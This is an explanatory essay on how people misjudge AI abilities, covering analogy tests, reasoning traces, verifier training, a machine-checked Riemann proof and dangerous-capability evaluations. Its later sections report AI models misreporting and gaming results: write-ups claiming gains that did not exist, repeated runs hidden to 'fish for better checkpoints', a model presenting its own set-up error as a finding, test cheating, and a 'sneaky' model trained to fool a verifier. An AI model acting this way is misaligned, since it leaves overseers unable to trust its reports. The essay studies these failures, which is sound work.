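The second condition can be hard to apply. In one kind of puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, and the solver has to change MNO in the same way, to MNQ. Language models did well at such puzzles, but Lewis and Mitchell found that they did worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which language models do badly without a tool such as one that runs code. Researchers should decide before they see the results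 whether counting positions is part of reasoning by analogy, since whether this reply succeeds depends partly on that.

Researchers can then remove the obstacle and test again. An earlier study compared people and models on sentences with nested clauses, but only the people received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better. To check that such help doesn't supply the ability being tested, researchers should also test the models on sentences unlike the examples, and give the same help to a system known to lack the ability.

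Extra computing time is a cleaner kind of help because it adds no information about the answer. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that had to complete a sentence by choosing what was "too big" when someone put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars. After a few internal steps it favoured "jars", and after more steps it favoured "glow sticks", the right answer. With only two options, the model could have been right by luck, but its scores on whole sets of reasoning problems also rose with more steps.

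If a model still fails after the obstacle is removed, it is less likely that the obstacle was blocking an ability the model has. Suppose a model with the ability would succeed 80 percent of the time once the obstacle is gone, and a model without it 10 percent of the time. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, one failure after the removal lowers the chance that the model has the ability to 18 percent (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9)). Someone who defends the model without naming an obstacle avoids this test, but also gives no reason to believe the model has the ability.

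The explanation should also fit the model's results on other tasks. If poor counting causes the failures with scrambled alphabets, the model should also struggle with other puzzles that need the same kind of counting, and it should improve on both when it can run code. Other causes need different checks. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) points out that a model may fail because safety training makes it refuse, or because it is too weak for a task that a better model could do.

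Researchers can also look for the ability inside the model. In one network trained on a form of addition, they found a general method while memorised answers were still interfering with the network's results on new problems. The results improved once training removed the memorised answers. Finding such a mechanism is not enough by itself, because a pattern inside a network may contribute little to what the network does. The evidence is stronger if disabling the mechanism makes the model fail and removing the interference lets it succeed.

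## Reasoning and proofs that people cannot follow

Before answering, reasoning models write out a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which usually makes the answer more accurate. The trace also seems to show how the model works without the special tools needed to find an ability inside a network. Readers can misjudge it, though, by taking strange text for weak reasoning or by believing that clear text shows how the model reached its answer when it doesn't.

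### Training on correct answers alone

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training rewarded the model for correct answers and for marking where its reasoning trace began and ended, whatever the trace contained. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. But its traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, which the reward did nothing to discourage.

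For the next model, R1, the researchers added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words

In a test on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, the extra reward kept the traces in one language, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. Making the traces more readable therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, at least in this small model.

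The researchers also trained R1 on thousands of examples of conversational, humanlike reasoning. This first step lowered the AIME score from 77.9 to 59.0 percent, a drop they attributed to having too few examples. Later training raised it to 79.8. The finished R1 was much better than R1-Zero at programming, but worse on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8 percent against 88.1) and on graduate-level science questions (71.5 against 75.8). The two models' training differed in many ways, so these gaps don't measure the effect of making the reasoning readable.

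A test based on preferences would have understated R1-Zero's mathematical ability. On ArenaHard, where a language model compares answers, R1-Zero scored 53.6 and R1 scored 92.3. Yet R1-Zero solved 95.9 percent of the problems in a standard mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3 percent. R1-Zero's low ArenaHard score was partly justified, because it was also much worse than R1 at following instructions.

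### Whether strange text means weak reasoning

Mixing languages can help a model reason. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview on mathematics problems in Chinese. When the researchers forced it to write only in Chinese, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. Part of the loss could come from the restriction itself, since the model had learned to write without one. On questions from China's university entrance exam, the researchers found signs that mixing may do harm.

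*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found similar drawbacks. In those studies, making models reason in the user's language lowered accuracy on tasks that need a lot of reasoning, especially in languages with little training data, but it helped with questions about local culture.

A reader could still notice, correctly, that mixed-language traces often end in wrong answers. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix languages more on harder tasks. Suppose a model solves 95 percent of easy problems and 50 percent of hard ones, and mixes languages on 20 percent of the easy problems and 60 percent of the hard ones. If easy and hard problems are equally common, the model will be right 61 percent of the time when it mixes languages and 80 percent of the time when it doesn't, even if mixing has no effect on accuracy. Mixing would be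 a valid sign that an answer is less reliable, because it is more common on hard problems, but it would not be evidence that the model reasons badly.

Some strange text may serve no purpose. A commenter on the forum discussion *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* quotes a phrase from OpenAI's model o3, "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that the phrase is an efficient shorthand, since it repeats a word. They suggest that o3's writing drifted because nothing rewarded it for sounding human.

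There is no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how much its reasoning traces help weaker models. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 traces from 12 models on mathematics, science and logic problems. They gave two much weaker models increasingly long opening sections of each trace and recorded how often the weaker models then reached the right answer. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81 percent of the problems, but its traces ranked 11th of 12 for helping the weaker models. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which solved 70 percent, ranked first.

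Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between models' accuracy and the helpfulness of their reasoning traces. The correlation in their published overall rankings is weaker, about −0.17, which is hardly evidence of a trend with only 12 models. The test also measures what helps a small language model, which may differ from what helps a person.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, had four groups of 25 people each rate one kind of text on 5-point scales. The four kinds were R1's own traces, summaries of those traces, explanations of R1's answers written afterwards, and correct step-by-step traces generated by an algorithm. R1's traces scored lowest on whether people could follow each step without confusion, at 3.46, compared with 4.84 for the algorithm's traces.

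Before asking people, the researchers had trained four small models on each kind of text, using questions about which events happened at the same time. R1's traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, while the algorithm's traces, which people found clearest, did worse than the summaries and explanations. This shows that people's ratings are a poor guide to which text makes good training material, but not that confusing text is better for the model that writes it. R1's traces were also long, and may have helped because they contained more material.

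### Right answers after irrelevant traces

It is hard to say whether a trace in ordinary language is correct, because readers can interpret it in several ways. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small models to find paths through mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Each training example had a maze, a trace and a correct path. The traces came from A*, a search algorithm that always explores next the square with the lowest value of

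distance from the start + estimated distance to the goal

The trace lists every square that A* considers. A computer program can replay it and detect any illegal step, such as moving into a wall.

The researchers trained other models on the same mazes and paths but swapped the traces, so that each trace described a search of some other maze. They then trained all the models with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct paths. The table shows each model's results on new mazes of the type it had trained on.

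| Mazes and training traces | Correct paths | Correct paths with a valid trace | Correct paths after further training | Correct paths with a valid trace after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| No loops, swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

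The models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace, but they found more correct paths than the others. Anyone judging by the traces would have badly underestimated these models, and would have thought that the model in the third row got worse with further training, even though its accuracy rose by 33 points.

The traces did help, since a model trained on mazes without loops and given no traces found only 10 percent of the paths. But they must have helped in some way other than by describing a search of the maze. Writing any regular text may help by giving the network more computing steps before it has to produce a path. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first and then recovered as they swapped more, which suggests that consistent traces matter more than meaningful ones.

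The checking program marks a whole trace invalid if it contains a single illegal step, so many of the invalid traces from models trained on correct traces may have been mostly right. These were also small models built for one kind of puzzle. The researchers report largely similar results with Qwen3 8B, a general-purpose language model, but that doesn't show that larger models' traces are irrelevant to their answers.

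The length of a trace can also mislead readers, who may take it as a sign of how much work the model had to do. The model trained on mazes without loops wrote longer traces for harder mazes of that type, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between trace length and the number of steps A* needed. On mazes with random walls, the correlation was 0.02. Someone who had learned to trust trace length on the first type of maze would have had no warning that it was unreliable on the second.

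### Clear text and how the model used it

Even when a trace is easy to read, people may not be able to tell which parts of it matter. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) used traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote while solving 15 easy mathematics problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, the deleted one had influenced it.

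They then asked 80 people with university degrees to pick the influential sentence from four candidates. Each person answered 50 questions. The average score was 29 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and nobody reached 50 percent. People who spent longer on a question did no better, and neither did those with a scientific background. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, their shared answer was right only 40 percent of the time.

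In one question, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence in the trace is "Each sprint is 60 meters." When the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" was deleted, the model instead began a different sentence about what to find first. Deleting an earlier sentence that repeats the 60 metres made no difference, although it looks like the obvious source, presumably because the model could get the figure from the problem itself.

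This example also shows a weakness of the test. The deletion changed what the model wrote next, but it may not have changed the calculation or the final answer. A reader who thinks the model multiplied 3 by 3 by 60 could be right about the method and still answer the test question incorrectly. The results show that people can't predict which sentences affect what the model writes next, which is a narrower failure than misunderstanding how it solved the problem.

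Participants scored 38 percent on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21 percent on Qwen-3's, which is slightly worse than guessing. So people can follow some models' traces better than others', though both scores are low.

### Training for solutions that people can check

Readers often don't need to know how a model found a solution, as long as they can check it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that rewarding a model only for correct answers made its written solutions harder for people to check. To counter this, they trained the model together with a much smaller one, called the verifier.

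The researchers repeated a three-part method over several rounds. They trained the verifier to predict whether a solution is correct. They rewarded a "helpful" version of the larger model for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" version for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The sneaky version's solutions expose the verifier's weaknesses, so the next round can train the verifier to reject similar solutions. The helpful version has to write solutions that the weaker verifier can recognise as correct.

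The training restored much of the lost clarity. As it went on, people with limited time got better at checking the helpful version's solutions, although they took no part in the training. The helpful version also became more accurate with each round, but less so than a model trained only for correctness.

People became worse at checking the sneaky version's solutions. Rewarding it for fooling the verifier produced errors that also fooled people, much as rewarding human approval made wrong answers more convincing in Wen and colleagues' experiment. An easy-to-follow solution is therefore good evidence of correctness only if the reader knows what the training rewarded.

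### A proof that a computer reads

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof in place of a human reader. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program checks each step, so a valid proof passes even if it is ugly or bewildering.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that people claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong, so mathematicians have good reason to be suspicious. Alpöge published only a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, not a paper that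 might have persuaded them.

The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons:

- Experts had carefully examined Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
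- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Two of the checkers come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false one, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

Only the first of these steps depends on people understanding mathematics, and it is essential. Suppose that someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly types "two numbers" instead of "two primes". A computer would accept a proof of that trivial claim, which would establish nothing about primes. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough for experts to read closely, so they can judge what the code proves without reading the proof itself.

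Nobody could have read the rest in a day, since 17 million lines would take more than six months at one line a second without a break. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard ones. A version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November and also passed Rubinstein's checks. It would take about 21 hours to read at the same speed. Most of the first version was evidently not essential to the proof, so its length was a poor measure of how difficult the argument had to be.

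### Correct proofs and understanding

A computer can establish that a proof is correct without anyone understanding why the result is true. In September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields Medallists published a statement about this difference, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they object that AI companies treat solving problems as the aim itself, when they see it as only a "tool and proxy" for the real aim of understanding.

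The medallists write that the solution of a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new insights, which mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until students could learn them. In lens model terms, a solved problem was a highly valid cue to better understanding. The cue becomes less valid if companies rush to announce solutions and leave nobody time to isolate the new ideas, much as tailored cover letters became less informative once applicants had an AI tool to write them. A mathematician who counts solved problems may still correctly judge an AI's ability to prove theorems, but overestimate how much people have learned.

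In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replies that ideas of understanding and proof have always changed. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that groups of mathematicians will interpret AI proofs as they have interpreted long human proofs.

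That work began almost immediately for the Riemann hypothesis. By 22 November, Rubinstein had used Claude and two other AI systems to write a 265-page draft guide to the proof in the style of traditional number theory. The draft reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but does not fully prove any of them. Readers could be confident that the hypothesis was true, because computers had checked the proof, but they could not yet follow the whole argument.

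## Whether appearance hides dangerous ability or inflates trust in safety tests

A proof checker's result doesn't depend on how strange a proof looks, and people who test AI models for dangerous abilities try to score them in a similar way when they can. Developers and government institutes want to know before a model is released whether, for example, it could hack into a company. Evaluators could dismiss a real ability because the model's work looks odd, or trust a weak system because its work looks polished. Either mistake requires someone to form an impression of the work between the model's attempt and the final decision. Some tests allow this much more than others.

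### Breaking into a network

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. A model either compromises the network or it doesn't. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

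*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A model that succeeds 78 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in 12 runs in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably above 78 percent.

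AISI also noticed that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. These behaviours did not affect the score, and the models would still have passed if they had got in by typing what looked like gibberish.

AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer". The test result showed that the experts had underestimated how fast models would improve. There is no sign that they underestimated this because earlier models' hacking looked clumsy.

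In this test, AISI switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than intended. People still have to judge how well the models would do against a company whose staff are watching the network.

A pass can also be misleading. Cybench is a set of hacking challenges, each of which hides a secret string for the model to find. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that models had come across one of these strings by accident, because someone had left it in a configuration file they could open. Anyone looking only at the score would have credited the models with hacking skill they had not needed. CAISI caught this by reviewing transcripts of what the models did, so it would also be a mistake to completely ignore how a model behaves.

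### Which attempts get a fair trial

Evaluators don't always have the time or equipment to try everything a model produces. Suppose a model writes 20 programs meant to break into a computer, and 4 of them work, but 3 of those 4 look like noise. A grader reads all 20 and runs only the 8 that look plausible. One works, so the grader reports 1 success in 20 attempts, or 5 percent, when the true rate is 20 percent.

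An attacker has no reason to be so selective and can run every attempt. If the true success rate is 20 percent, ten attempts have an 89 percent chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). At the grader's figure of 5 percent, that chance would be only 40 percent. Testing more attempts would not correct the estimate if the grader kept screening them in the same way. With 200 attempts, the grader would report about 10 successes, and the 95 percent confidence interval would be roughly 2 to 9 percent, which excludes the true rate of 20 percent.

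The same grader could also overestimate the model. If they ran none of the programs and counted every plausible one as a success, they would report a success rate of 8 in 20, twice the true rate, and 7 of those 8 programs would not work.

An easy precaution is to run a random sample of the rejected programs. If the grader runs 6 of the 12 that looked like noise, they have a 91 percent chance of finding at least one that works, which would show that the screening is unreliable.

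AISI's earlier results show why rare successes matter. Its range The Last Ones has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18. Someone who watched only one or two of those seven could have concluded that the model gets stuck a little past halfway. AISI counted the three complete attacks and called Mythos Preview the first model to solve the range.

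Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges "at least once". Counting this way suits a test for a dangerous ability, because an attacker may need only one success. It is a poor measure of reliability, for which an average success rate is better.

Irregular's harder tests also suggest a risk in choosing tasks by how difficult they look. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. The rise from medium to hard may be chance, or the two groups may be closer in difficulty for a model than their labels suggest. Either way, an evaluator who expected the same tasks to be hard for models and people might skip the hard challenges after seeing a model fail at medium ones.

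### When the test is at fault

If a model fails a test, the evaluator has to decide whether it lacks the ability or something in the test blocked it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an AI model getting this wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks from its own work, including running a small pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the tested models could do.

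The error could be large. If the tested models would have answered 80 percent of questions correctly without the cut-off, and the cut-off runs were no harder than the rest, they would have scored 62 percent (0.78 × 0.8). Epoch's staff noticed the flaw, but a reader who saw only the conclusion might well have believed it.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5 before its release, it used an AI system to check the model's reasoning for signs of this. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

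Reading a model's reasoning is a good way to catch cheating that appears in the text. Finding no cheating there is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because people often can't tell from a reasoning trace how the model reached its answer, and an AI reviewer may have the same problem. The checklist helps because it covers things the reasoning can't show, but its value depends on the developer's knowledge and honesty.

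### Work that only experts can mark

Human impressions matter most in tests that have no answer key. In red-teaming, for example, people try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Epoch AI notes that this often involves subjectively rating the model's level of risk.

Research skills are also hard to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurements of the abilities that could let AI speed up AI research. Public models now succeed half the time at tasks that have checkable answers and would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. But researchers also have to choose what to study and recognise which results matter, and a computer can't simply mark those judgements right or wrong.

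METR therefore had its own staff judge some of the work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, says that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were nevertheless rated "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the bar must be lower than practical usefulness. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

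Current models can all write a fluent proposal, so polish evidently did not persuade METR's staff that the designs were useful. It is harder to know whether the staff rejected a good design that looked strange. They will discover that an accepted test is useless when they try to use it, but if they reject a useful test, nobody tries it and they never learn of their mistake. Graders can therefore learn from this feedback to distrust polish, but not to give odd ideas a chance. METR could check whether its staff are too harsh by trying out a few rejected designs chosen at random.

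### A gap of 17 points

Epoch's hand grading comes closest to a comparison between expert judgement and ordinary tests. Its graders used a rubric of the requirements they would expect an employee's work to meet. A model's score is the percentage of requirements it meets, and 100 percent means that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of six models scored 100 percent on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

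Experts may have seen weaknesses that the benchmarks missed, but the gap could also arise because models with equal overall scores can have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the index for the previous versions. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Astra led in mathematics and trailed in software engineering, 164 to 167. If Epoch's tasks draw more on the skills at which Claude is better, that is enough to explain the gap.

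Models also rank differently on other tests of professional work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but found it poor at software engineering.

Epoch's graders could also have scored Claude higher because they liked its style. The October results count somewhat against this, because Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra the same average of 65 percent. If the graders still preferred Claude's style, Claude should have come out ahead again, unless the new version's style had changed. A better test would be to rewrite both models' work in one style, hide which model produced it and have the graders score it again.

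A rubric probably helps, because a grader who has to check whether a pilot experiment was set up properly can't rely on a general impression. Epoch's staff also do these jobs themselves, and knowing the particular task seems to protect readers from being misled better than general education does. The flawed experiment that GPT-6 Astra presented as a finding is therefore better evidence than the 17-point gap that experts can spot the flaws in a convincing report.

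In some of Epoch's tasks, appearance is part of the work. Fable 5.1 made a cluttered graphic that would teach a reader less than the clean one a human designer made. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes another test, in which experts compared AI and human work. The AI lost mainly because it formatted results badly or did not follow instructions exactly, and less because of factual errors. Clients care about formatting, so the experts' verdicts may be fair. But a later model could win many of these comparisons by formatting its documents better, without knowing more about law or medicine.

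Using AI models as graders would remove human taste from the process, but Hong found that models preferred their own output to human work that Epoch's staff considered better. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models in which greater ability did not reduce this preference and sometimes made it stronger. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that models trained to have different characters only slightly preferred stories from their own character or model family.

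A model may favour its own work without recognising its style. If it gets a fact wrong when writing a report, it will probably make the same mistake when grading the report. Such errors should matter more in research than in fiction, which could partly explain why Garg found such a small effect. Whatever the cause, an evaluator shouldn't let a model choose which of its own attempts people will see.

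### Reports that were better than the research

The clearest example of work that was more polished than substantive comes from another Epoch project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a new way to train language models. Researchers compared the results with those of a human-written paper that the models had not seen. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time.

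On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement. The figure fell to 15 percent once the researchers corrected for the method's slower training and excluded gains from outside the scope of the task. Fable's method did not improve performance, contrary to the claim in its write-up.

Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average. In its notes, Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its repeats in its write-up at all. In the write-ups, both models also described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work those methods were based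 on.

Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check all of an AI's research carefully. Their colleagues could do this because they had the models' transcripts and results. A manager with only the write-ups would have been much less likely to spot the problem. Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval can make wrong answers more persuasive, which would make spotting it even harder.

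None of the safety evaluations discussed here clearly shows evaluators dismissing a real ability because it looked odd, or approving a weak system because it looked good. Epoch's reviewers caught the inflated results, and AISI counted every successful attack. This is only limited evidence that evaluators don't dismiss real abilities, because an evaluator who rejects a working attack without running it won't know that it worked. Institutes could look for such mistakes by running old attempts that graders rejected on sight.

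### The costs of being wrong

Evaluators also usually have to use judgement to turn test results into a decision. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI models at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had in the period to October 2025. METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check how METR weighed it.

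When the evidence is unclear, the decision to release a model should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that a tenth of models are dangerous, and that dangerous models succeed in 20 percent of attempts at some attack while safe ones succeed in 2 percent. The table uses the earlier example of a grader who sees 20 attempts, 4 of which really work. It shows how likely the model is to be dangerous if the grader's report is taken at face value, and whether to release it. If releasing a dangerous model does 99 times as much harm as holding back a safe one, the developer should hold a model back whenever the chance of danger is above 1 percent. If it does 9 times as much harm, the limit is 10 percent.

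| Successes reported | Chance that the model is dangerous | Decision if a missed danger costs 99 times as much | Decision if it costs 9 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (grader runs everything) | 98% | Hold back | Hold back |
| 1 (grader misses three) | 2.3% | Hold back | Release |
| 0 (grader misses all four) | 0.2% | Release | Release |

A very cautious developer would still make the right decision if the grader missed three of the four successes, but caution does not help if the grader misses all four. A cautious developer will also hold back more models that are safe.

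OpenAI tested Astra before release and said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in OpenAI's rules. One way for a model to reach this level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI increased its testing of safeguards and security controls without waiting for proof that Astra had reached it. This cautious approach makes it harder for graders to dismiss strange successes, because they would have to show that the ability is absent.

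In everyday use, the harm from trusting a chatbot too much can be much closer to the harm from trusting it too little. Suppose each correct answer saves 15 minutes and each wrong one wastes an hour. Using the answers without checking them then saves time overall if more than 80 percent are right. Someone who trusts a smooth chatbot that is right only 70 percent of the time loses an average of 7.5 minutes per question. Someone who avoids a clumsy one that is right 90 percent of the time misses out on saving an average of 7.5 minutes per question. Either person can also change their mind the next day, whereas a developer can't take back a dangerous model once other people have downloaded it. Trusting too much is the more serious mistake for a question about chest pain, where a wrong answer could do far more harm than wasting an hour.

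Overestimating an AI's competence is more dangerous than underestimating it when the AI is supposed to make other systems safer. A developer that overrates a model's hacking ability may delay a release unnecessarily, but one that overrates a model's ability to monitor other AIs or do safety research may rely on protection that doesn't work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people may not notice their errors.

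Chen and colleagues avoided relying on human judgement by having AI systems research problems that existing benchmarks could measure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The AI systems' best methods beat those of 28 experienced people, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on a benchmark the AI systems had not used during development. For safety problems without such benchmarks, a person still has to decide whether persuasive research is right.
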